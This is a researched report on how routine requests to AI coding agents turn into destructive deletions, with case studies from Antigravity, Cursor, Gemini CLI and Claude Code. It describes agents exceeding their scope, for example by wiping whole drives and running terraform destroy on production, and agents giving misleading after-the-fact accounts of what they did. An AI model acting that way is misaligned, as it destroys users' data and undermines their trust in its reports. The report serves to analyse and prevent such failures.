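# Contextual degradation in agent pipelines: how harmless instructions turn into destructive actions

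## How an instruction reaches the program that carries it out

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line, files, email or a cloud provider's interface. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the model chooses the commands to carry it out. Contextual degradation is the loss or alteration, between request and action, of information that determined what the instruction meant or permitted. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. Such degradation matters most when a routine request, such as tidying a folder or freeing disk space, leads to a destructive action, which is one that deletes, overwrites or disables something and is hard to undo.

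This report covers cases in which a person wants something ordinary, no outsider interferes, and something goes wrong between the request and the command. Malicious instructions, such as text an attacker plants in a web page or email to make an agent act against its user, are a separate problem.

### The steps from request to machine

A person who delegates a task to an agent also gives it the authority to carry out the task and leaves some of the decisions to it. Information can go missing before any software runs, because people leave out what they take for granted. An instruction is underspecified when it omits a limit or detail that the person still expects the agent to observe. Often the missing detail is the scope, meaning the set of files, systems or records that the instruction should affect. Someone who writes "delete the old reports" has certain reports in mind but hasn't specified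 which folder they are in or how old they must be.

The words then go to the harness, the software around the model that assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness puts the person's message last, after several others. These earlier messages describe the file and network permissions, the folders Codex may write to and when it must ask first. They also contain any standing instructions from the user's configuration, the current working directory and the name of the user's command shell. All of this together is the context, which is everything the model can read when it chooses its next action. The model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to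 the context and queries the model again. One message from the person can lead to hundreds of such calls.

The person's wording is unchanged at this step, but context the harness had no way to collect may be missing, such as a remark in a meeting or the fact that a folder has a misleading name. The harness also adds information that affects the meaning. For example, "Delete the old reports" refers to different files depending on the working directory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a short summary or drops it. A restriction from an early message may be lost as a result.

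Some systems add an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. It passes on the work in a handoff, which may be a message, a summary or a plan. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on the company's agent software, describes how a parent agent passes part of its work to a subagent. Unless the subagent starts as a "fork", with a copy of the whole conversation, the parent passes it only a single string of text. The subagent also has its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and usually a file of project notes, but it does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. If the person told the orchestrator to leave the archive alone, and the project notes do not mention this, the subagent receives that instruction only if the orchestrator includes it in the text.

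Information is also lost on the way back. Intermediate results stay inside the subagent, and its final message goes to the parent, which may summarise it again for the user. A subagent can also start its own subagents, which lengthens the chain. According to *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, repeated summaries first lose source links, qualifiers and open questions, and after two rounds only the conclusion remains. The slides present this as a rule of thumb, without measurements. Limits on scope can be lost this way because they are often written as qualifiers, such as "only on the test machine". The slides recommend stating an objective, an output, the tools and the boundaries in every delegation, and passing on original files instead of paraphrases.

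The executor is the agent that issues the command or tool call that changes something. In a simple setup, the model that talks to the person is also the executor. With an orchestrator, the executor may be an agent whose context never contained the person's message.

Even when a decision is sound, the shell, the program that interprets commands, can change the resulting command before it takes effect. *SC2115*, a rule in ShellCheck, a tool that checks shell scripts for errors, covers commands such as `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which deletes the contents of the folder named by the variable STEAMROOT. If the variable is empty, the path becomes `/*`, and the command deletes everything in the system's root directory. Replacing `$STEAMROOT` with `${STEAMROOT:?}` makes the command fail when the variable has no value.

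The command finally reaches the machine or database server that carries it out. The machine or server may refuse the command for lack of permission, but it has no access to the conversation and treats wanted and unwanted deletions alike.

### What "clear the cache" can refer to

Suppose a developer working on an online shop types "clear the cache" to an agent. A cache is a store of copies or results that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. The instruction sounds harmless because the word "cache" implies that the contents are replaceable. However, she could mean any of at least four different stores.

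Compilers leave generated files in a project's build folder, and developers delete them when a program keeps behaving in the old way after a change. In the programming language Rust, the command for this is `cargo clean`, which deletes the entire "target" directory if the user gives no options, according to Rust's *cargo-clean(1)*. The next build then takes longer. The option `--dry-run` lists what would be deleted without deleting it. A setting can move the directory out of the project, so its location is not quite certain.

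Package managers download the software components that a project uses and keep their own store. The documentation of npm, the package manager for JavaScript, calls this store "strictly a cache" and explains that npm automatically fetches damaged contents again. Clearing the store should never be necessary except to reclaim disk space, so the command to clear it requires the extra word `--force`. A developer who clears the store loses some downloads, which is a nuisance mainly if she is offline.

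The browser also has a cache, which holds copies of images and other parts of web pages. Google's *Clear cache & cookies* explains that some sites load more slowly after a user deletes the cache. Cookies are separate files that sites create to save browsing data, including the data that keeps a user signed in. People often delete the cache and cookies together, and then have to sign in again and lose some of their settings.

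Deleting the fourth store can affect other people. A website keeps a session for each visitor, a record on the server that can contain the login and, in a shop, perhaps the basket. In Django, a framework for building websites, one line of configuration sets where sessions are stored, and so determines whether an instruction to clear the cache logs visitors out. The default is Django's main database. Django's *How to use sessions* also describes a faster setting that keeps sessions only in the cache, for which it recommends Memcached or Redis, two programs that hold data in memory. With that setting, clearing the cache destroys the session data and logs the visitors out. Another setting writes every session to both the cache and the database. If the cache is cleared, Django reads the sessions from the database, and the visitors stay logged in.

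The commands for clearing such a store often delete more than their names suggest. In Laravel, another web framework, an application can mark its entries with a prefix, but Laravel's *Cache* warns that flushing the cache ignores the prefix and removes all entries, including those of other applications that share the store. Django's `clear()` also removes all entries, not only the application's own, as a reply in the forum thread *How is cache.clear() supposed to work?* confirms from the manual. Redis' *FLUSHALL* describes a command that deletes every entry in every database on the server. It also clears the snapshot file on disk, so the most readily available backup is lost too.

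A colleague at the next desk would rarely delete the wrong store, although the sentence is no clearer to her. She heard what the developer was complaining about a minute ago. The developer probably means the build folder if an edited program still runs the old code, the package store if the disk is full, and the browser cache if only the developer sees an old logo on a page. If the live shop shows outdated prices, the developer probably means the shop's own cached data, and she would remove the prices but leave the sessions alone. She also knows whether a server has real customers on it, which other teams use it and where the sessions are. If she is missing one of these facts, she can ask before she deletes anything.

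### The permitted actions as a set

A little notation makes the dependence on context exact. Let *w* be the words of the instruction, and let *M(w)* be all the actions on this particular system that the words could describe. Let *C* be the restrictions that the context contains. The permitted actions are then

*A(w, C)* = { *a* in *M(w)* : *a* violates no restriction in *C* }.

If some restrictions are lost, leaving a smaller collection *C′*, then *A(w, C)* is a subset of *A(w, C′)*, because any action that satisfies every restriction in *C* also satisfies those in *C′*. The set of permitted actions therefore stays the same or grows, even though *w* is unchanged.

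For the developer's shop, take four actions that "clear the cache" could describe:

- *a₁*: delete the project's build folder
- *a₂*: empty the package manager's store
- *a₃*: clear the browser's cache and cookies
- *a₄*: empty the Redis server, which holds the only copy of the customers' sessions

Suppose that two restrictions apply. The agent must stay inside the project folder (*r₁*), and the customers must stay logged in (*r₂*).

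| Restrictions in the context | Permitted actions |
| :- | :- |
| Stay inside the project folder; keep customers logged in | *a₁* |
| Stay inside the project folder | *a₁* |
| Keep customers logged in | *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃* |
| None | *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃*, *a₄* |

Losing the restriction about customers has no effect by itself, because the restriction to the project folder already rules out emptying the server. But if the folder restriction is also lost later, nothing protects the sessions. A system can lose a limit in this way and keep working normally for some time.

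The formula covers only the loss of restrictions. If a permission is lost, such as "you may also empty the test server", the set shrinks and the agent does too little. If a restriction changes on the way, a different set replaces the original. For example, a summary that turns "keep the customers' sessions" into "keep the customers' records" protects the wrong data. A larger set also doesn't make a deletion certain, since a model with four candidates may choose the mildest or ask. The set describes what the instruction leaves open, but experiments are needed to find out which member the executor picks.

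### Misreading and execution mistake

An executor can delete the wrong thing through a misreading or an execution mistake, and the two are easy to confuse afterwards. Neither is an established term. A misreading is a deliberate action based on a wrong understanding of what the person asked for or allowed. In an execution mistake, the executor understands the request correctly but issues a command that does something else.

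Suppose that the Redis server has two databases, one with live sessions and one with test data, and that the developer wants to delete only the test data. An executor misreads the instruction if it takes "the cache" to mean the whole server and sends `FLUSHALL`, which does what the executor intended. Another executor understands that only the test data should go but makes an execution mistake. It selects the test database and sends `FLUSHALL`, assuming that the command empties only the selected database, as `FLUSHDB` does, but `FLUSHALL` empties every database on the server.

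In both cases the server receives the same command and the same sessions disappear, so an investigator cannot tell from the damage alone which of the two happened. The evidence, if the harness kept it, is in the earlier steps: the model's plan, the text of the handoff, and the choice of database just before the deletion.

Misreading an instruction and carrying it out wrongly call for different prevention. A reminder that the server holds live sessions might have stopped the misreading, but it would not have helped the executor that was already trying to preserve them. A check on the command itself would have been more useful there. Contextual degradation also cannot explain every misreading, because a model can have every relevant fact in its context and fail to apply one of them. It can, however, contribute to an execution mistake, for example when a handoff omits the exact path that an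 earlier command had found.

### Authority to act

An executor's ability to delete something depends on its tools, its credentials and the permission rules that the harness enforces, regardless of whether it understands the request. Anthropic states that the built-in subagents in Claude Code, its programming agent, inherit the parent conversation's permission rules. A subagent that is not a fork, however, starts without the conversation itself. If a developer defines a new subagent and lists no tools for it, it gets every tool available to subagents. Unless someone intervenes, tools and permissions therefore pass down the chain more completely than the reasons for using them sparingly.

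Developers can also use this separation as a protection. If they list only the tools for reading and searching files, the subagent's session has no other tools, so the subagent cannot edit or delete a file however badly it misunderstands the task. An instruction in a prompt cannot guarantee this. In its advice on how many subagents Claude may start, Anthropic notes that an instruction "only steers Claude" and advises developers to also set limits, which the software enforces whatever the model decides.

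Let *P* be the set of actions that the permissions allow. *P* does not depend on the words or on what the model has read. A misreading or an execution mistake can produce an action outside *A(w, C)*, but not one outside *P* as long as the enforcement works.

The protection depends on which tools the enforcement covers. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects through MCP, a standard for attaching outside services to a model, have to enforce their own limits. An agent whose shell cannot write outside one folder may therefore still have a connected tool that can empty a database.

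## "Clear the project cache": the deleted drive in Google Antigravity

On 27 November 2025 an AI agent deleted the contents of a whole drive while trying to clear the cache of a small software project. The agent was part of Antigravity, a programming environment that Google had announced nine days earlier and that used its Gemini 3 model. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) draws on the user's Reddit post and an interview with him. He also published a video of his screen. Almost all the public evidence comes from him, so the entry in the public AI Incident Database, *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026), describes the deletion as reported, not confirmed.

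The user is a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who asked The Register to call him Tassos M. He is not a developer and knows only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He wanted a program to help photographers choose a few good pictures from a large number. It would let him rate each picture and then sort them into folders by rating.

He needed to restart the app's server while troubleshooting, according to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*. Clearing the cache was a step in that restart. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) gives a folder called `.vite` as an example of what the agent should have deleted. Vite is a tool that runs a web app on the developer's own computer, and it keeps prepared copies of the app's components in that folder. Deleting them normally makes the next start slower.

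Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without the user's approval. Other Reddit users criticised him for this. He accepted part of the blame, but also blamed Google for building a tool that could issue such a command unchecked. He told them that nothing in the setup had suggested a safeguard such as a backup or a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

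### The command and the damage

The AI Incident Database and How-To Geek both give the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. Its parts work as follows:

- `rmdir`, short for "remove directory", deletes a folder.
- `/s` extends the deletion to every file and subfolder inside. Without it, `rmdir` refuses to delete a folder that still has something in it.
- `/q`, for "quiet", suppresses the question whether the user is sure.
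- `d:\` is the root of drive D, the top folder that contains all the others.

The first three parts of the command are normal for clearing a cache folder, which is rarely empty. The path alone determines whether the command does a routine cleanup or wipes a drive. Notebookcheck prints the path as `d:`, without the backslash. In Windows, `d:` normally means the current folder on that drive, so the damage fits the version with the backslash better.

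`rmdir` deletes files without sending them to the Recycle Bin. Tassos tried Recuva, a file-recovery program, but it could not restore most of his pictures and videos. Several reports therefore describe a total loss, but The Register notes that, according to his Reddit comments, he had already backed up most of the lost material on another drive.

It is also unclear whether the deletion reached the project itself. Notebookcheck reports that only the current project folder survived, but TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* lists code among the losses. Windows often refuses to delete files that a running program has open, so the project folder could plausibly have survived.

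### Who raised the cache

The accounts disagree on whether Tassos asked the agent to clear the cache or the agent proposed it. One version comes from Landymore's article in the online magazine Futurism, *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, which relies on the user's video.

| Account | How the cache came up |
| :- | :- |
| Landymore | Tassos wanted to restart the server, and the agent told him that this required deleting the cache |
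| Windows Central | The restart required deleting the cache, and Tassos asked the agent to do it |
| TechRadar | Tassos asked the agent to clear the project's cache |
| Notebookcheck | Tassos wanted to use the agent to delete temporary cache files |
| The Register | Leaves open who raised it |
| How-To Geek | The agent attempted a routine cleanup; leaves open who raised it |

The first three accounts can all be true. Tassos may have wanted a restart, the agent may have replied that the cache had to be cleared first, and he may then have told it to go ahead. Landymore's version of the first step is somewhat preferable because he ties it to the video, but The Register's interview does not settle the question.

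Who first suggested clearing the cache affects what kind of failure this could have been. If Tassos chose the words "clear the cache", the agent had to work out which files he meant and could have got that wrong. If the agent proposed the step, it was interpreting its own plan, and the user's wording had little to do with the outcome. In either case, he agreed at most to deleting a project's cache. Turbo mode then removed the step where he would have seen the actual path.

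### A misread request or a garbled path

TechRadar and Notebookcheck both write that the AI "misinterpreted" its task. If that is literally true, the agent mistook the whole drive for the project's cache, or for the project itself, and deleted it deliberately. Neither account includes evidence that the agent intended to delete the drive.

In the notation of the previous section, losing restrictions can enlarge the set of permitted actions *A(w, C)*, but never beyond *M(w)*, the actions that the words could describe. Erasing a drive full of photographs is not in *M*("clear the project cache"), so a forgotten rule such as "stay inside the project folder" cannot alone explain the deletion. The agent would also have had to misjudge what was on the computer, for example by assuming that the project occupied the entire drive.

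The alternative is an execution mistake, in which the agent selected the right folder but the path was altered before it reached the shell. The agent told Tassos that the command "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive" instead of the project folder, which supports this explanation. How-To Geek attributes the deletion to a "path parsing error", but it relies on the agent's own reading of the logs, so the two statements count as one piece of evidence.

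Better evidence that such a thing can happen comes from Cursor, a competing programming tool. On 15 June 2026 a Cursor user asked the agent to move his project folder from drive C to drive D. The move succeeded, and the agent then tried to delete the empty original folder. His forum post, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, reports that the command deleted about 200 GB and forced him to reinstall Windows. Unlike Tassos, he published the command as the harness had stored it. With a shorter path, it looked like this:

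`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\me\Desktop\old\""`

The stored description of the command was "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", and the full path to that folder was in the command. The agent had thus picked the right target before anything went wrong. The post blames the nested quotation marks. The likely sequence is this:

1. `cmd /c` starts the older Windows shell, cmd, and gives it the text inside the outer quotation marks to run.
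2. The inner quotation marks are there to hold the path together. The agent put a backslash before each of them, which in Linux shells and many programming languages marks a quotation mark as part of the text.
3. Neither cmd nor PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, treats a backslash that way. The quotation mark after the first backslash therefore ends the text early, and the command becomes `rmdir /s /q \`.
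4. A single backslash stands for the root of the current drive, so `rmdir` starts there.

The recorded output fits this explanation, as it consists of about 95 KB of "access denied" messages for paths such as `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1`, which start at the root of the drive, not in the folder on the desktop. The user used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search his backup of Cursor's data and reconstruct the events, but the company's support staff replied that the behaviour was already known on Windows and that `cmd.exe` can resolve such a path incorrectly.

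Other Cursor users describe the same pattern. In *Agent wiped D*, the user asked the agent to delete files from the current session. An ordinary deletion failed because one of the programs was still running, so the agent switched to `rmdir` with faulty quotation marks and erased about 80 GB. Folders in use survived in this case too. In reply to *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, Cursor's staff wrote that a path can "collapse to the drive root" between PowerShell and cmd. Another post, *Agent Shell*, gives steps for reproducing the fault on a disposable drive.

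This makes a garbled path plausible for Antigravity, which also runs shell commands on Windows, but does not prove it, because Cursor is a different product with its own harness. Antigravity did have at least one related fault. A user's analysis in *Antigravity IDE WSL Project Crash* traces a failed installation to single quotation marks that Windows does not recognise, though nothing was deleted. Some commenters on the November incident suspected an unquoted space in a folder name. That guess explains less, because the path would split at the space. `D:\photo app\.vite` would become `D:\photo` and `app\.vite`, neither of which is the root of the drive.

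The model may also have composed the wrong command itself, a possibility that the word "garbled" obscures. If the agent submitted exactly `rmdir /s /q d:\`, the path already named the root and the shell changed nothing. If the agent submitted a longer path with faulty quotation marks, `rmdir /s /q d:\` only describes what the shell ended up doing. The stored tool call would settle which happened, as it did for Cursor, but the press accounts do not reproduce it.

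Google is best placed to determine the cause, but it does not appear to have published a finding. A spokesperson told The Register that the company was "actively investigating what this developer encountered". The AI Incident Database had nothing newer from Google when it created its entry four months later, on 28 March 2026. The entry files the incident under "lack of capability or robustness", but software assigned that category, so it does not establish the cause. On the available evidence, an execution mistake is more likely than a misreading of the instruction, but it is unclear whether the path failed in the model or in the shell.

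### What the agent's explanation is worth

Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's apology at length. After the deletion, Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete all the files on his D drive. It replied that he had not, that it was "horrified" and that this was "a critical failure on my part". The way these systems produce text gives little reason to treat such a reply as a confession, a first-hand account of what the agent was thinking, though readers can easily take it for one.

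A model generates each reply from its context. When Tassos asked his question, the context held the earlier conversation, whatever commands and output the harness had kept, and the question itself, which already named the damage. The model had no separate memory of how it had arrived at the command. It read a log and generated a likely explanation, as another model or a person could have done from the same log. The reply shows this, since it refers to looking at the logs from a previous step and uses the word "appears".

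The agent first said that its command had targeted the wrong location. When Tassos wrote that he had lost everything, the agent answered, according to Fudzilla, that the command had been "critically mishandled by the system". Both explanations could be true if the shell garbled a correct path. But the second moved the fault from the agent's command to the computer, and no one outside the chat had done any new investigation between the two replies.

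The second reply also incorrectly states that the `/q` flag made the command bypass the Recycle Bin. That flag only suppresses the confirmation prompt, and `rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without it.

Such statements can still point an investigator to the relevant step, and any command they quote can be compared with the log. In the Cursor case, the agent also attributed the deletion afterwards to a problem with quotation marks. That diagnosis was apparently correct, and it is credible because of the stored command, the output and the reply from Cursor's staff. Text written before the deletion is stronger evidence of intention than anything written after it, because the damage could not yet have influenced it. The description "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd" is evidence of this kind, but nothing comparable is public for Antigravity.

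### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

An earlier case of data loss lets us compare an agent's explanation with a user's own analysis. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarises the analysis he published on 25 July. Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.

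The command to create the folder, `mkdir`, failed. The agent carried on as if it had worked and began to move the files one at a time. On Windows, `move` renames a file if the destination folder does not exist. Suppose the missing folder was to be called `new` and there were three files, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first command renames *a* to `new`. The second gives *b* the same name, overwriting *a*, and the third gives it to *c*, overwriting *b*. Only one file remains, called `new`, with the contents of *c*. By Gupta's account, this is how he lost all his files but the last.

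Gupta shared his analysis on a discussion site as anuraag2601, under the title *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. A commenter there quoted a reply in which the agent said that `mkdir` had probably failed and that the later commands had sent the files to "an unknown location". Gupta agrees about `mkdir` but not about the location. Each file had overwritten the one before, so a user who believed the agent would search the disk for files that no longer existed. The Register mentions the opposite error by an agent on Replit, another programming platform. It told a customer that his deleted database could not be restored, but he then restored it.

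Gupta's case is an execution mistake with a different source from the one in Cursor. The missing information was that the folder did not exist on the machine. Nobody disputes what Gupta had asked for, and the shell carried out each command as Windows defines it. According to WinBuzzer, his main criticism is that the agent never checked whether `mkdir` had succeeded before it moved anything. Listing the folder would have shown the problem while all the files were still intact. The AI Incident Database also bases its entry on Gupta's report, which is more detailed than most but is still a user's account, not a finding by Google.

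### Later reports of deleted drives

Other Antigravity users have since described similar losses on Google's developer forum. Their claims are unverified, and some seem internally inconsistent.

*CRITICAL BUG* dates the loss to 21 July 2026. The user who posted it was using the agent to download scientific journals in bulk. After a download error, he told it to stop, delete the working folders from that session and start again, and it erased most of drive C. His first post describes decades of unrecoverable files, but later in the thread he writes that most of his files were in the cloud and that he has recovered them. He also complains at first that the agent ran the command without confirmation, but later describes how a long run of harmless requests conditions a user to click "approve", so it is uncertain whether he approved this command himself.

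He suggests that the agent either misread the path or ignored the earlier conversation, which had limited the work to the journal folders. The second would be contextual degradation as this report uses the term. But the agent's apology, which he pasted into the thread, gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`, exactly what the faulty quotation marks in Cursor would leave behind. If the agent copied the command correctly from its log, the loss can be explained without a forgotten instruction, but the thread contains no log to confirm this.

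Alves, in *Antigravity Delete My C*, reports two deletions on different computers, about two months apart. In the first, he lost his projects, photographs and the recovery phrases for his cryptocurrency. Before the second, he had asked the agent to close every program using his workspace folder so that he could delete the folder. A misreading is easier to imagine here, because he mentioned the deletion, although he planned to do it himself. A reply on the forum included an apology and a promise of an internal investigation, but no cause. Another user recommended switching off the setting that lets the agent access files outside the workspace.

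In September 2026 a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported on 25 September. The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had ordered 11 repairs and told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, and the last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

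The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the computer, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned out the mirror, the deletion followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. It also destroyed the file contents stored in Git, which records a project's earlier versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

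If the account is accurate, the agent had a clear instruction to protect the originals and chose a folder it was allowed to delete, but it did not establish where the folder's contents actually were. The developer has since deleted the post, and both articles rely on it for the number of files and the sequence of events.

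## "Remove the duplicates": a website's infrastructure destroyed through Terraform

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the servers and database of an online course platform while Claude Code was cleaning up after an interrupted change. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He had asked the agent to delete only some duplicate resources from earlier that evening.

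Fortune (2026) and other outlets covered the case in March, but the main source is Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds several details. Neither includes the agent's log, so the sequence of events is known only from his account, though he had little reason to invent one that mostly blames himself.

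### Terraform's record of what exists

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, sets up servers, networks and databases at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer describes the resources a project should have in text files called the configuration. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with what already exists and lists the necessary changes, and `terraform apply` carries them out.

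The configuration uses names that the engineer chose, while AWS identifies each resource by an ID. Terraform connects the two in a state file. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the file links a server called "foo" in the configuration to the machine `i-abcd1234` at the provider. Early prototypes of Terraform had no such file and relied on tags attached to the resources, but not all resources or providers support tags.

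According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform by default stores its state in a file called `terraform.tfstate` on the engineer's own computer, where it can get lost. Terraform checks the real resources before each operation and updates the file, but it only checks resources that the file already lists. If the file is missing, Terraform therefore plans to build everything from scratch, even if all of it is already running.

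The command `terraform destroy` uses the same file. It terminates every resource in the state and leaves everything else alone, as HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* explains. Normally it first lists what it will delete, warns that "There is no undo" and waits for the user to type "yes". An automatic approval option skips this confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes the command as a convenient way to remove temporary development resources and says users will not normally want to destroy long-lived production objects. A user can preview the deletion with `terraform plan -destroy`, or restrict it to one resource and its dependencies with `-target`. Without `-target`, the command does not name the resources it will delete.

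### From a shared setup to the destroy command

Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, from a simple hosting service to AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform and wanted to add the new site to the same setup so that both could share a private network and a bastion, the machine administrators use to enter that network. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it to save, by his estimate, $5 to $10 a month.

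At about 10 p.m. Grigorev had the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He had recently changed computers and believed that the state file was in S3, Amazon's online file storage, but it was still on the old machine. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so the agent was applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. By the time he stopped it, Terraform had created some of the resources.

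Grigorev's AWS account now contained the production system and a partial copy of it. He wanted to delete only the new resources, so he told the agent to identify them with AWS's command-line tool. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder, including the state file, on his old computer and transferred the archive to his new one. Thinking the cleanup had finished, he pointed the agent to the archive.

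The agent was in fact still deleting resources. Grigorev did not notice when it unpacked the archive into the folder where it was running Terraform, replacing the current state file with the old one. The agent then said it could not continue as before and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the command run. At about 11 p.m. the course platform went offline. Its database, private network, server cluster, load balancers and bastion were gone.

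*Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the command wiped both sites. Grigorev's narrower account is preferable because he names only the course platform, and the new site had barely begun its move to AWS.

The nightly backups had disappeared too. Deleting a database from Amazon's managed database service also deletes its automated backups by default, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Backups made by hand survive. That page says the automated backups "can't be recovered", but AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* advises anyone who deletes a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days.

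Grigorev upgraded his support plan around midnight, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff replied within 40 minutes and found a snapshot, a saved copy of the database, that he could not see in his own account. They had restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in a single table of course answers. While he waited, he rebuilt much of the other infrastructure with Terraform. This went fairly quickly because the configuration fully describes the servers and network, but it contains none of the students' work. He writes that without Amazon's copy, the records of the older courses would have been permanently lost.

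### The same request before and after the file changed

If the agent had run `terraform destroy` a little earlier, before it unpacked the archive, the command would have done what Grigorev wanted.

| | Before the agent unpacked the archive | Afterwards |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Request | Delete only the new duplicates | Delete only the new duplicates |
| Command | `terraform destroy` | `terraform destroy` |
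| Resources in the state file | Those from the interrupted run | The course platform's production resources |
| What the command deletes | The remaining duplicates | The production database, network and servers |

The left-hand outcome is an inference from how Terraform works. The record was empty at 10 p.m., so it could list only what the interrupted run had created. The right-hand outcome may have been even further from the request than it looks, because the file from the old computer predated the duplicates and could not have listed them. If that file completely replaced the newer one, the command deleted the production system and left any remaining duplicates running. Grigorev writes that the command wiped out "more than just the temporary duplicates", which suggests that it deleted some of them too, but he does not list which resources each step removed.

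The condition for a safe deletion is easy to state. Let *S* be the state file, *R(S)* the resources it lists and *N* the new duplicates. The command deletes *R(S)*, so it stays within the request only if

*R(S)* is a subset of *N*.

Swapping the file changed only *R(S)*. The permitted actions, *A(w, C)*, never included deleting the production database. The same command now had a different effect because the folder had changed, so it could become dangerous without the agent forgetting a restriction.

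Fortune identifies the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. While the old state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could not delete the production system, because Terraform had no record of it. The deletion became possible when Grigorev supplied the file. The file was accurate, and in almost any other situation it would have made Terraform safer to use.

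The agent's announcement before the deletion suggests an execution mistake. The agent was struggling to remove the remaining duplicates one by one and presented the command as an easier way to do the same job. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agent's stated reason, that Terraform had created the duplicates, was equally true of the production system. Tom's Hardware instead says the agent followed the newly arrived state file and cleared everything to prepare for a correct setup. In that case, the agent would have misread the instruction and deleted production deliberately, but nothing in Grigorev's account supports this explanation. Grigorev also words the announcement differently in the post-mortem and the interview, so neither version is a reliable transcript.

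### What Grigorev said and what he took for granted

According to the post-mortem, Grigorev told the agent to distinguish new resources from production ones, but it describes the limit on deletion only as something he wanted. In the interview, he recalls telling the agent "this is production, don't touch it", and asking it to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. If he remembers correctly, he stated the central restriction explicitly. The post-mortem, written within days of the event, does not mention the prohibition or the list, so it is uncertain how much of this he actually typed.

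He also gave the agent the archive. He writes that he did this so it could compare the new resources with the archived ones, but it is unclear whether he told it so. An agent given only the instruction "here is the old Terraform folder" could reasonably unpack it where Terraform runs, since a person who has lost a state file usually wants it back. An instruction to read the file without putting it in the working folder would have ruled out that interpretation.

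His other beliefs apparently remained unspoken:

- The state file was in online storage. This was wrong from the start, and he discovered it only after the agent had begun to create duplicates.
- The agent had finished deleting by the time he handed over the archive. He says in the interview that he could have checked.
- The current state file still listed only the duplicates when he accepted `terraform destroy`.
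- The nightly backups would survive if the database did not.

He saw the command and understood what it does, but his approval offered no protection because he was mistaken about which resources were in the current state file. In the interview he says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`. The agent had unpacked the file itself, so the relevant facts were probably in its context unless the harness had removed them. Without the log, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent had lost track of the swap or still had a record of it and failed to connect it with the next command.

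Grigorev does not blame Claude. He writes that he relied on it too heavily and treated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as steps he could delegate, which removed the last check. This is a judgement about responsibility, and the agent may still have made the technical error.

### The changes he made afterwards

Grigorev's later safeguards apply at different points in the sequence, and some of them would have prevented more than one step.

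| Change | What it would have stopped |
| :- | :- |
| State file in S3 | The creation of duplicates, because Terraform would have had a record of the existing resources |
| A separate Terraform project for the new site | The attempt to recreate the course platform, and with it any need to fetch the old file |
| No file writing by the agent | The unpacking of the archive over the current state file |
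| Grigorev reviews each plan and runs the commands himself | The first `apply` and the final `destroy`, provided he reads the list |
| Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting on the database | The final `destroy`, which would have ended in an error |
| Deletion protection in AWS | The deletion of the database, but not of the servers around it |
| Nightly copies in S3, independent of the database and Terraform | No step, but he could have recovered without Amazon's hidden snapshot |

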